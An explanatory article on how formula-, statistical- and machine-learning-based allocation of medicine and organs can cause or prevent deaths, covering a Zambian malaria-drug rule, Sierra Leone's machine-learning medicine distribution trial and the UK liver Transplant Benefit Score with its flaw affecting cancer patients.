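# Deaths from automated allocation of medicine, food and water

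## What misallocation is and how its deaths are counted

Governments, hospitals and aid agencies often have too little medicine, food or clean water, or have enough but in the wrong place, so somebody has to decide who receives what. Officials used to make that decision by hand. Many now leave some or all of it to a fixed formula, a statistical model or a machine-learning system (software that derives its rules from patterns in past data). The allocator is the person or system that makes the decision, such as a pharmacist with a notepad or a program that ranks thousands of patients overnight. An allocator's mistakes can kill people, for example when someone dies because the dose they needed sat unused in the next district.

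### Shortage and misallocation

A shortage exists when the total supply is too small to meet the total need. Misallocation occurs when needs go unmet that the same total supply, distributed differently, could have met. A nurse whose clinic has run out of medicine cannot tell which is the cause, but a shortage calls for more supply and misallocation calls for a better allocator.

Zambia had a fairly pure case of misallocation in early 2010. In *The Impact of Inventory Management on Stock-Outs of Essential Drugs*, Leung, Chen and colleagues (2016) used 975 photographs of paper stock cards to reconstruct the stocks of a malaria drug, artemether-lumefantrine, in 145 clinics. Up to 30% of the clinics had a stockout (a period with none of a product) in some pack size during the first quarter, when malaria peaks, while the national warehouse held more than 800,000 adult courses. An arithmetic rule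 on a paper form determined the allocation, without any AI. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some facilities in Sierra Leone also ran out of medicines while others held a surplus of the same ones.

It is unclear how common this is. A review of 28 articles, *Stock-outs of essential medicines among community health workers*, found that about 29% of these workers had stockouts, and that distribution problems were a more frequently reported cause than purchasing, storage or local stock-keeping. But "distribution" presumably includes late trucks as well as bad decisions about where to send them.

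Economists have tried to measure the cost of misallocation separately from the cost of shortage. In February 1974, under price controls, the United States was about 9% short of petrol. More than 90% of sampled stations in Connecticut and Massachusetts were rationing fuel or had run out, while Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and Wyoming reported no problems. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer, 2026) estimates that having the fuel in the wrong places cost between 1 and 9 times as much as having less of it. *The Misallocation of Housing Under Rent Control* (Glaeser and Luttmer, 2003) argued that misallocation can cost more than undersupply when scarce flats go to tenants at random. These are losses in money, and the petrol range is wide because nobody observed what stranded drivers would have paid. The pattern still matters for medicine, because some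 places can run out completely even when the national shortage is small.

### The parts of an allocator

The Zambian rule forecast demand by averaging the quantities each clinic had issued over the last three months. It used that forecast to set a target of four months' stock, and the monthly order was the target minus what the clinic already had on the shelf or on the way. Delivery took about two weeks to the district and another four, on average, to the clinic.

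Leung and colleagues simulated this rule, and their results closely matched the recorded stockouts. In the simulation, malaria cases start to rise in December, but that month's order is small because it is based on three months of low demand. The January and February orders are much larger, but rain slows the deliveries and they arrive in April. The clinic therefore has none of the drug from February to early April, when demand is highest, and receives about five months' worth in May, when people no longer need it.

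More elaborate allocators add an explicit objective, the quantity that designers build an algorithm to maximise or minimise. Bastani, Bastani and Chung (2024), in *Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning*, use expected unmet demand:

$$\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n}\max(D_n - a_n,\,0)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_n a_n \le S$$

Here $D_n$ is the uncertain demand at clinic $n$, $a_n$ is the amount sent there and $S$ is the total stock. The maximum with zero keeps a surplus at one clinic from cancelling a shortfall at another. A computer draws many possible demands from the forecast and finds the allocation with the smallest average shortfall.

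This objective counts only units of unmet need, so it can rank very different allocations equally. If two clinics need 60 and 40 doses and only 50 exist, sending them 50 and 0, 10 and 40, or 30 and 20 leaves 50 needs unmet in each case. The formula treats all three as equally good, even if the patients at one clinic are far sicker, and an incidental detail then determines which is chosen. Albrecht and colleagues prove a similar result for petrol under a price ceiling, where sellers earn the same everywhere and a one-cent difference in delivery cost can therefore redirect the entire flow. Constraints are the usual protection against such extremes. Sierra Leone's medical supplies agency, for example, holds back a reserve and sets a minimum and maximum for what each facility receives.

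The last part is feedback, because what a clinic dispenses this quarter becomes data for the next forecast. A clinic with an empty shelf dispenses nothing, and a naive formula counts this as zero demand. Leung and colleagues warn that the resulting small orders can cause more stockouts, repeating the cycle. The standard correction divides total consumption by the number of months in which the product was in stock. If a clinic dispensed 60 doses in three months but was empty for one of them, the corrected rate is 30 a month, while the plain average is 20. The correction works only if someone recorded the empty month. About 40% of Sierra Leone's monthly consumption figures were missing when Bastani and colleagues wrote. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reported that the gaps cluster in understaffed clinics where need is greatest.

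An allocator can fail at any of these parts:

- With a wrong objective, the program succeeds at the wrong task: Chung and colleagues point out that the surest way to minimise the number of stockouts can be to send nothing to a few of the busiest facilities.
- With wrong data, a sound method produces a bad allocation because the records are missing, stale or false.
- Distribution shift is a change in the world, such as an epidemic or a flood, that makes the data a model learned from a poor guide.
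- Decisions are unstable when a trivial change in an input flips who is served and who goes without.
- Breakdown without fallback happens when the system stops and no working manual procedure remains.

Zambia's rule mostly suffered from something simpler than distribution shift, since the malaria season comes every year and the formula left it out.

### How much people hand over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish four functions that designers can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A spreadsheet that forecasts demand automates the analysis and leaves the choice to a person. A decision-support system also recommends an allocation, but a person still decides. In more automated systems, the allocation goes ahead unless somebody uses an override, the power to set it aside. In the most automated systems, the allocation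 takes effect and nobody on the spot has the authority to change it.

The formal role people have in an allocation system can be a misleading guide to whether they correct its errors. In Zambia's pilot, 12 districts each had a new employee dedicated to inventory, and a team at the national warehouse reviewed the clinics' requests. These staff made sure that clinics followed the rule closely, so the rule's error went uncorrected. In Sierra Leone, officials could override a machine-learning system, and their final allocations overlapped with its recommendations by 89% to 100%. This overlap could mean that the recommendations were good or that the officials had stopped checking them.

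Handing over the execution as well brings a separate risk. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested thirty people in a simulation. Automating the execution helped most in normal operation, but people it had removed from the work recovered worse when the automation failed.

### Counting the deaths

The number of deaths to set against an automated allocator is

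deaths = people deprived × (risk of death without the supply − risk of death with it),

summed over every period until someone corrects the error, minus the same figure for the human baseline. The human baseline is the outcome if people had allocated the same supply with the information they had. Leaving it out would charge the program with every death under its management, including those that a human manager would also have failed to prevent.

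In a simple example, clinic A needs 60 doses a quarter, clinic B needs 40, and 100 are available, so a perfect allocator would leave nobody out. An algorithm sends 30 to A and 70 to B, leaving 30 people at A without a dose. If 10% of patients die untreated and 1% die with treatment, the expected result is 30 × 0.09 = 2.7 extra deaths. A manager who knew nothing about the clinics and split the doses evenly would leave 10 people at A without a dose, for an expected 0.9 extra deaths. Compared with that manager, automation adds 1.8 deaths a quarter.

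Each of the thirty people at A represents an exclusion error, in which the allocator denies a supply to someone who is entitled to it or needs it. B has thirty doses too many. If its staff give a dose to someone who is not entitled to it or does not need it, that is an inclusion error. If the doses expire on the shelf, they are waste rather than inclusion errors.

Over a year, the result depends heavily on whether anything corrects the split. The table compares three allocators. It assumes that new patients arrive each quarter and that B's surplus does not carry over. The first program repeats its error. Each quarter, the second divides the 100 doses in proportion to what each clinic dispensed the previous quarter.

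| People at A without a dose | Program repeats 30/70 | Program follows last quarter's use | Manager splits evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Quarter 2 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| Quarter 3 | 30 | 8 | 10 |
| Quarter 4 | 30 | 4 | 10 |
| Extra deaths in the year | 10.8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

If nobody notices, the first program adds 7.2 deaths in a year. The second adds about 1.7, nearly all of them early on, and by the third quarter it does better than the manager. The measure can also be negative. A program that sent 58 and 42 from the start would leave two people without and save about 0.7 lives a quarter compared with the even split.

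Real inputs are much less certain than these, partly because a stockout does not deprive everyone equally. *Impact of Drug Stock-Outs on Death and Retention to Care* (Pasquet, Messou and colleagues, 2010) followed 975 HIV patients in Abidjan who had been on treatment for at least six months. Those who stopped treatment because of a stockout had 2.83 times the hazard of dropping out of care or dying (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 6.44). Those who switched to other drugs showed no clear increase (1.21, interval 0.46 to 3.16). So the "people deprived" are those left without a substitute, who may be far fewer than those whose usual drug ran out. Because the 2.83 combines dropping out with dying, it cannot be used in the formula as a risk of death.

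Analysts have used the same arithmetic for cuts in aid, where the supply disappears and no allocator is at fault. Impact Counter, a website that estimates deaths from a halt to PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, starts with 920,000 women who use services to prevent transmission to their children. It multiplies them by the difference between a 40% transmission rate without treatment and 1% with it, divides by four for a three-month pause, and takes 47% of the result as PEPFAR's share. That gives about 42,300 infected children. It then assumes that 10% of them die within the period, which gives a modelled estimate of 4,230 deaths.

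The choice of baseline can affect the death count as much as any of the risks. The Center for Global Development (2025), a Washington think tank, multiplied the fall in American aid spending by an estimate of lives saved per dollar. The implied toll for 2025 was about 510,000 deaths when the fall was measured from 2023 spending, and about a million when it was measured from 2024 spending. Neither figure allows for other donors or governments replacing some of the lost aid.

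Projections of lives saved need the same caution. The World Bank's *Zambia study shows stronger supply chains for key drugs* (2010) reported that children's malaria drugs were available in 88% of health centres in the pilot districts, against 51% in the comparison districts, and estimated that expanding the pilot nationwide could save 27,000 children by 2015. The pilot's main evaluation covered October to December 2009, and clinics in the pilot began running out again within weeks, as the season changed. Better distribution very likely did save some children, but the 27,000 is a forecast that assumes the availability measured in those months would last.

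### Why few deaths can be traced to an allocator

The first term of the formula, the number of people deprived, is usually unknown. Clinics record the medicine they hand out, but seldom the patients who ask for it and leave without it. Chung and colleagues say they could not observe such patients in Sierra Leone. Other patients never ask. *Pharmaceutical Availability across Levels of Care*, a study of facilities in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda, says people may be less willing to visit a clinic that has run out before. Health workers in Eswatini, interviewed for *Health system actors’ perspectives of prescribing practices in public health facilities*, described sending patients to private facilities when the public stock ran out. Patients who could not pay for the medicine or the journey often stopped treatment. If one of them dies at home months later, any record of the death will probably name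 the disease, and nothing in it will show how the medicine was allocated.

The human baseline is just as hard to observe, because once a program has made the allocation, nobody sees what the officials would have done. Introducing the program in some districts while others keep the old method partly solves this problem. If the underlying need is the same under both methods, each extra dose that patients consume is one less unmet need, even though nobody recorded the people turned away. Chung and colleagues measured the change in doses under their system this way. Converting that change into deaths still requires the two risk figures, which usually come from other patients in other places.

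## Medicine distribution by machine learning in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone has provided free medicines to pregnant women and young children since 2010. Every quarter, its National Medical Supplies Agency divides 70 to 100 products among more than a thousand public health facilities. Since 2023 a machine-learning system has recommended how much each facility should receive, and the government tested it in a field trial before adopting it nationwide.

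### The spreadsheet it replaced

Under the earlier system, the agency sent stock to the 16 districts, and each district divided its share among its clinics. Facilities usually requested their average consumption over the previous three months. Officials typically set aside 70% of a product for clinics and 30% for hospitals, then gave each district a share based on its population, poverty and requests. If there were 100,000 tablets and a district's share was 10%, its clinics would get 100,000 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 7,000 tablets.

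An Excel tool did most of this arithmetic. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues write in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning*, a preprint of the 2026 *Nature* paper, that district managers changed many of the tool's figures by hand because they thought the figures didn't match their clinics' needs. Bastani and colleagues add that officials were so short-staffed that they sometimes worked from the previous quarter's requests.

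In the first quarter of 2022, 42% of the facilities' needs went unmet, partly because supplies were short. Donors provide 70% to 80% of the supply, and the amounts vary so much that the standard deviation is often about as large as the mean. Misallocation also contributed. In Tonkolili district that quarter, 10% of the facilities with earlier stockouts were short again, while 22% of the facilities with stock had a surplus that others could have used.

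### From records to shipments

The system starts with monthly records of what each facility received, dispensed and had left. It discards records that do not add up, records that contain only zeros, and the highest and lowest 5% of values. It also discards months with a stockout, when consumption understates need. On average, this leaves 28 reliable data points for each product at each facility.

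Individual facilities have too few records for separate forecasts, so the researchers train one model across all facilities and many products. The model can then use patterns from similar clinics when it forecasts for a clinic with few records. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a clinic dispensed more than 50 doses last month. The inputs include recent consumption, location, type of facility and time of year.

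The weakness of this sharing is that the gaps are concentrated in poorer areas, so the model would mostly learn from better-off ones. To counter this, the researchers add artificial records based on population. They estimate how many people live within reach of each facility, then multiply by the proportion who are women and children and by the average use per person. The fewer real records a clinic has, the more the artificial ones pull its forecast towards what a population of that size would normally need.

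The next step, decision-aware learning, changes what counts as a good forecast. Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, point out that errors at well-stocked facilities are often harmless, since those facilities need no delivery anyway. Suppose the agency has 100 doses for three clinics:

| | Clinic W | Clinic X | Clinic Y | Average error | People without a dose |
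|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on the shelf | 200 | 0 | 0 | | |
| True demand | 100 | 60 | 40 | | |
| Forecast 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Forecast 2 | 130 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

Forecast 1 has the lower average error, but an allocation based on it sends 50 doses each to X and Y and leaves ten people at X without one. Forecast 2 is badly wrong about W, but W has plenty of stock either way, and an allocation based on Forecast 2 reaches everyone who needs a dose.

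To favour the second kind of forecast, the researchers first train an ordinary model and work out the allocation it would produce. They then train the model again, giving more weight to the cases in which that allocation fell short:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{t,n}\left(\mathbb{1}[\text{short}_{t,n}] + c\right)\left(\mu_\theta(x_{t,n}) - \xi_{t,n}\right)^2$$

Here $\xi_{t,n}$ is the demand at facility $n$ in period $t$, and $\mu_\theta(x_{t,n})$ is the forecast. The weight is $1+c$ where the first allocation fell short and $c$ elsewhere. In the example, the first allocation left only X short. With $c = 0.1$, Forecast 1 scores 1.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 120 and Forecast 2 scores 0.1 × 900 = 90, so training now favors Forecast 2. On historical data, the weighting reduced unmet demand by a modest 5% compared with the same system without it.

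Finally, a computer finds the allocation with the lowest expected unmet demand, after subtracting what each facility already has. It handles each product separately and allocates central stock to facilities without first dividing it between districts. Agency managers and district pharmacists review the result before it becomes final. The servers cost $30 a month.

### The 2023 trial

In 2023 the government introduced the system in five randomly chosen districts out of 16. The analysis covered 312 facilities there and 746 in the other 11 districts, which kept using the spreadsheet. Officials had already fixed the total supply and the amounts for those 11 districts, so the program could only divide what remained among the five.

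The researchers measured access by consumption. The simplest method would be difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change over time. If consumption rises from 50 to 62 in the trial districts and from 50 to 52 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the program is 10. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program. Synthetic difference-in-differences relaxes this assumption by giving some comparison facilities more weight than others, so that their weighted average follows the same path as the trial facilities before the program. It also gives more weight to the quarters before the program that best match those after it began.

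The estimated rise in consumption was 19%, and the plain method gave 21%. Some of the other figures changed between the preprint and the published paper. The final figures here come from *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026), the dataset released with the paper, and from Penn Today:

| | Preprint | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in consumption in the five districts | 19% | 19% |
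| Rise at facilities with earlier stockouts | 44% | 32% |
| Women and children under five | 3.7 million | 2 million |

The preprint said the system had improved access for 3.7 million people, while the final abstract describes a nationwide system "covering" an estimated 2 million, many of whom would presumably have received their medicine under the spreadsheet too.

The preprint also reports a 36% rise in the three districts that followed the recommendations most closely. This figure is hard to compare with the 19%. The underlying estimate is 0.362 on a standardised index of consumption, which appears to have been rewritten as a percentage. The method also treats the other two districts as if they had not used the program, although their shipments differed from its recommendations by only about 7% and 11%. Any gain in those two districts therefore counts towards the estimate for the other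 three.

### How much the 19% shows

The trial gives fairly good evidence that the new system distributed supplies better than the old one. The size of the improvement is less certain, partly because of how the index was calculated. Products differ greatly in volume, so the researchers rescaled each one before averaging. The preprint's formula subtracts the product's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which would put the average facility near zero. But the preprint reports a rise of 0.124 as 21%, which implies a starting level of about 0.6. If the researchers only divided by the standard deviation, the percentages are real rises in average use. If they also subtracted a mean, the percentages overstate the rise. For example, if a product's mean and standard deviation are both 100 doses, a clinic that goes from 150 doses to 160 goes from 0.5 to 0.6 on the index, which is a 20% rise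 on the index but a 7% rise in doses.

The index also gives every product equal weight, although the products in the study included ampicillin, an antibiotic, as well as plastic aprons and dispensing envelopes. A rise in the average could mean many lives saved or very few, depending on which products it came from.

Another weakness is that only five districts received the program. The p-value (below 0.01) comes from an analysis of 1,058 facilities, but the government assigned the program by district, and facilities in a district share the same roads, weather and managers. The p-value therefore probably understates the uncertainty. The comparison was also short. The researchers had three quarters of data from before the trial, and the government extended the system to the whole country at the next allocation.

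Missing records could also affect the estimate. After the program started, 20% of the records for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin were missing in the trial districts, compared with 68% in the comparison districts. Chung and colleagues filled the gaps in three ways and still found increases of 0.037 to 0.076 on the index, smaller than the 0.124 from the plain method. They also compared the allocated products with 25 others that the agency distributed by a different method, and again found a substantial rise.

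Even an exact figure for consumption would be an imperfect measure of access. Consumption can rise because a nurse with more stock treats patients she would otherwise have turned away, or because she gives medicine more freely to people who need it less. The fall in stockouts was not statistically significant, although the program does not try to minimise them.

Nobody measured the system's effect on deaths. It helps to allocate drugs for haemorrhage after birth and the seizures of eclampsia, so better distribution could plausibly save mothers' lives in Sierra Leone, which has 717 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births.

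### A weak human baseline

The trial compared the machine-learning system with a spreadsheet that managers had corrected, the relevant human baseline in Sierra Leone. The spreadsheet itself seems to have been poor. In a test on historical data with low supply, the machine-learning system left 98% less unmet demand than the spreadsheet, but only 27% less than a simple rule that divided stock by the number of women and children in each area. These figures imply that the simple rule would have left roughly 97% less unmet demand than the spreadsheet. The calculation is rough because both figures are averages across products, but it suggests that most of the improvement on the spreadsheet did not require machine learning.

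The improvement in the field was much smaller than in this test. If facilities met 58% of needs before the trial, as they did in early 2022, a 19% rise in consumption would bring them to 69%. Unmet demand would fall by about a quarter, from 42% to 31%. One likely reason for the smaller improvement is that the historical test used the spreadsheet's output without the managers' changes, which may have corrected many of its mistakes. Other causes of unmet demand cannot be fixed by any allocation program. Concern Worldwide's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone*, updated in June 2026, reports that poor roads, heavy rain and weak coordination still delay deliveries.

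Some of the benefit may also have come from allocating directly to facilities. Vledder, Friedman and colleagues (2019) tested a related change in Zambia, without machine learning, in a trial across 439 facilities in 24 districts. In one version, district stores kept their own stock and packed the clinics' orders. In the other, the national warehouse packed a parcel for each clinic and the district store only passed it on. According to Leung and colleagues, clinics in the second version had far fewer days without stock than clinics in the first version or the comparison group. The organisers had made sure that the national warehouse was well stocked with the drugs they studied, but Sierra Leone's agency cannot count on having enough stock. More than a third of Zambia's original 74 districts later moved to the new system, according to the World Bank.

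Better information can help even when people still make every decision. *SMS for Life*, a pilot in rural Tanzania, used text messages to track clinics' stocks of malaria drugs. The proportion of facilities that lacked at least one of the drugs fell from 78% to 26% in 21 weeks. The pilot had no comparison group, and stocks partly followed the delivery schedule, so some of the fall may have happened without it.

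Few trials of this kind exist. *Taking stock*, a plan for evaluating contraceptive supply in Senegal, found that most earlier studies were small pilots that defined stockouts in different ways. There is even less evidence about how newer AI systems affect patients. IT-Online's *Accelerated AI adoption could strengthen African health supply chains* (2026) summarises a consultancy's survey of 20 such systems. One, used in more than 5,700 Ethiopian facilities, reportedly cut planned purchases by about $38 million. Another reportedly reduced stock at private pharmacies in Morocco by 20%. The companies reported these results themselves. A pharmacy with less stock may also run out sooner when demand rises.

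### Epidemics and false records

An epidemic would differ sharply from the data used to train the Sierra Leone system. Those data leave out the highest 5% of values and every month with a stockout, which are the records an outbreak is most likely to produce. A random forest also cannot forecast more than the highest demand in its training data, because each forecast is an average of past values. If no clinic in those data used more than 300 units in a quarter, the forecast will not exceed 300, even if 1,000 patients are about to arrive. Because recent consumption is one of its inputs, the system can respond after an outbreak has raised consumption, but only at the next quarterly allocation. Until then, an official has to notice the problem and send more medicine.

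False records could leave a clinic without medicine even when the total supply is sufficient. Chung and colleagues solve a simplified version of the optimisation in which demand is equally uncertain everywhere. In that version, every facility that receives a delivery falls short of its forecast demand by the same number of units. Suppose two clinics with empty shelves each need 90 doses and the agency has 180. A clerk types an extra zero, and the program forecasts 900 for the first clinic. The total forecast is now 990, which is 810 more than the supply, so an equal split would leave each clinic 405 short. The second clinic's forecast is only 90, so it gets nothing and the first gets all 180.

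The same arithmetic can leave small clinics short even when the records are correct. If a hospital needs 200 doses, two clinics need 20 each and only 180 exist, the hospital gets all 180. The system in use estimates uncertainty separately for each facility, so a small clinic with steady demand would lose less than in this example. The gains at facilities with earlier stockouts also suggest that the program did not deprive them of medicine during the trial.

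Several safeguards make the typing error less dangerous. The program rejects records whose figures do not add up, although a clerk who enters the wrong figure consistently would pass that check. The population-based records make an extreme forecast less extreme. The agency's maximum for each facility would also help, but Bastani and colleagues report that officials base it on past consumption, so a false record of high consumption could raise it.

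The population estimates can also be inaccurate because they assign people to facilities by travel time. In Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the Paper*, one of the researchers recalls visiting small clinics and finding that they were often unreliable or closed, so patients in urgent need travelled to larger facilities. The estimate for such a clinic would include patients who now go to a larger one.

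## The score that ranks UK patients for liver transplants

On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK's waiting list for a liver, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. Since March 2018, it has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to rank many of the patients on the list each time a liver becomes available. The score estimates how much longer each patient would live with that liver than without it. The formula uses conventional statistical models of survival, not machine learning.

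### From local doctors to a national ranking

The earlier system offered livers to hospitals, and the first offer usually went to the UK transplant centre whose geographic zone the liver came from. Doctors there gave it to their sickest patient with a suitable blood group and body size. A very sick patient in Leeds could therefore miss out on a liver that went to a less sick patient in London.

The National Liver Offering Scheme offers each liver to a named patient anywhere in the country, starting with the one who scores highest for that liver. The patient's doctors can refuse the offer, but they normally can't pass the liver to someone else on their list.

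The score applies only to livers from donors who died from a brain injury. When a donor died because the heart stopped, doctors at the nearest centre still choose the recipient. The scheme also randomly selects about a tenth of the livers that reach its main list for patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whose need the score would not reflect. Waiting time counts for these patients, but not for most others.

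NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that surgeons transplanted 6,623 livers from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025. About 2,400 of them, or 36%, went to patients whom the score had selected.

### How the score works

The formula uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, diagnosis and kidney support, and seven about the donor. It puts them into two models, which predict survival on the waiting list and survival after a transplant. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), the original waiting-list model was based on 4,827 registrations between 2006 and 2012, and the transplant model on 3,484 operations in the same years.

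Each model starts from a baseline curve, $S_0(t)$, which gives a typical patient's chance of still being alive at time $t$. It then adjusts the curve by the patient's relative risk, $r$:

$$S(t) = S_0(t)^{\,r}$$

If a typical patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year and this patient's risk is twice as high, the estimate is 0.8² = 64%. The score is the area between the two adjusted curves over five years:

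$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^{5}\left[S_{\text{with}}(t) - S_{\text{without}}(t)\right]dt$$

The area under a survival curve is the average time a patient can expect to live within the period, so the score is the number of days gained over the next five years. It can't exceed about 1,826.

The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes this objective as a mixture of two others. Giving livers to the people most likely to die without one would keep deaths on the waiting list low, but some of those patients might not live long after the transplant. Giving them to the people who would live longest with a new liver would add more years of life per organ, but more of the sickest patients would die waiting.

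### The effect of stopping at five years

Nothing that happens after the fifth year affects the score, which can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose that doctors knew exactly how long each of these patients would live:

| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 40 years | 15 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 37 years | 14 years |
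| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

The younger patient would gain 23 more years of life than the older one but has half the score. Both would survive the full five years after a transplant, so their scores differ only because the older patient would die sooner without one. When most recipients survive five years, a score meant to measure benefit mostly measures how urgently patients need a transplant.

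This order can save more lives. If a second suitable liver arrives in two years, giving the first to the 65-year-old saves both patients, but if the 30-year-old gets the first, the 65-year-old dies after a year. About 70% of people who join the elective list for a liver alone receive a transplant within two years, so many patients whom the score passes over get a liver later. But if new patients with higher scores keep arriving, the 30-year-old could wait until it is too late.

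PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, endorsed the general approach before the scheme began but was concerned about the five-year horizon. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response with other patient groups, attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data and asks for more weight on later years now that more data exist. The newer data would help extend the estimate of survival after a transplant. Survival without a transplant is harder to estimate over a longer period, because few patients are still waiting after two years. Most have had a transplant, died or left the list by then, and even the existing five-year estimate relies on extrapolation. A lifetime score would also put older patients at a disadvantage almost by definition.

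### Whether total deaths fell

The scheme's own evaluation is favourable. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, built the two survival models from national records and tested them on patients whose data they had not used to build them. They simulated allocation by need alone, by survival after transplant alone and by the combined score, then compared deaths and years of life. The combined score performed best. They also compared real outcomes before and after the launch. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years (p < 0.0001), survival from joining the list improved (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not get worse.

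The longer record is less clear, with some years much better than before the scheme and at least one slightly worse. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant reports yearly figures between 6% and 12%. Within two years of joining, the range was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after.

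The supply of livers fell after the scheme began, so a worse year doesn't show that the score stopped working. Transplants from deceased donors fell by 13%, from 1,017 in the year before the scheme to about 883 a year afterwards, while new registrations stayed close to 1,170 a year. The later period includes the pandemic, when several centres closed temporarily. With fewer livers for a similar number of new patients, deaths on the waiting list would probably have risen even if allocation had been just as good. Changes in donors, patients or treatment could also partly explain the early improvement. A comparison of before and after can't separate these causes, and no part of the UK kept the old system as a control.

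The scheme probably prevented some deaths in its first two years, but the evidence doesn't support a particular number of lives saved since 2018.

### Cancer patients

The first reported problem with the score affected patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver, usually in people who already have chronic liver disease. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), examined national reports from the first three years, excluding the months when the score was suspended because of the pandemic. Patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

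A further test added a tumour to each of a set of simulated patients with chronic liver disease and changed nothing else. A tumour should shorten survival without a transplant, or at best leave it the same. The score instead predicted longer survival, by a factor of 2.08 for a small tumour, 1.49 for a large one and 2.07 for several tumours. A patient who developed cancer therefore became less likely to be offered a liver.

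The data used to build the score may explain how this could happen. Its designers fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, and the original cancer model had only 660 complete records. Few of those patients remained on the list after two years, so the later part of the model's baseline curve was based on very little data. Each baseline curve also depended on the year in which patients registered. The designers assigned all new patients to the earliest year in the data, 2006 for most and 2009 for those with cancer, and the curves for different years differed widely.

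NHS Blood and Transplant had investigated the problem before the letter appeared. In 2021 its statisticians replayed one year of the scheme, from April 2018 to March 2019, with 1,194 registrations and 559 donors. They tried 14 versions of the score, including these four:

| | Deaths or removals for deterioration | Livers to cancer patients | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 61 | 66 | not given |
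| Original score | 49 | 26 | 4,086 |
| Newer list data, earliest baseline year | 51 | 15 | 4,131 |
| Newer list data, latest baseline year | 45 | 116 | 3,740 |
| Version recommended | 48 | 82 | 3,886 |

The two middle versions use the same patients and differ only in the baseline year, a technical setting that patients and surgeons would not see. Changing it raised the number of livers for cancer patients from 15 to 116 but changed estimated deaths by only six. Results can be this unstable when very different allocations score almost equally well on the objective.

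When choosing a version of the score, the statisticians considered how livers would be shared among patients as well as deaths and years of life. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list, and the working group rejected versions that gave them far too few livers or more than their share. The version it recommended replaced the doubtful baseline curves with curves based on published survival data. The group estimated that this version gave up about 5% of the patient-years under the original score, or 200 years, to distribute livers more evenly. That choice is defensible, but it required a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from a survival model.

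The fault may have caused about six deaths or removals in a year. In the replayed year, 18 of the 256 cancer patients (7%) died or became too ill, compared with 4.6% of everyone else. At the lower rate there would have been about 12, and the simulation of the recommended version also gave 12. This estimate is rough because tumours can grow too large for a transplant under any system and the 12 comes from a simulation.

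The new version took effect in October 2022, five months before the letter, but the letter's figures describe the original score. The letter led to further correspondence, including a reply that July by Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023), *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant made another correction, so that being a hospital inpatient no longer had an effect in the model for patients without cancer. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

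### Younger patients

Correcting the score for cancer patients probably made it harder for younger people to get a liver, because cancer patients tend to be older. In the simulation of the recommended version, people aged 60 or over received 45% of the livers, compared with 38% in reality. The number of livers going to people aged 17 to 39 fell from 91 to 78.

The patient groups also cite modelling published in 2024 that looked at age directly. It took 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were sick enough to join the list. The modelling combined their test results with synthetic data and compared the scores of two age groups:

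| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is a standard British measure of how severe liver disease is, based on blood tests, and patients normally need a score of at least 49 to join the transplant list. Some older patients could have ranked high enough to be likely to get an offer with a UKELD below 49. Many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to rank that high.

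The five-year limit explains only part of this. Under it, the two groups' predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days, although the younger patients would probably live decades longer. But the large gap in the scores comes from survival without a transplant, which the model predicts to be about 600 days shorter for the older group at the same measured severity. Older people with equally bad blood tests may really die sooner. The estimate could also be wrong, because the model was fitted to data from a waiting list on which doctors had been giving livers to the sickest patients. People close to death often received a transplant, so the records understate how many would have died without one. The designers tried to correct for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list.

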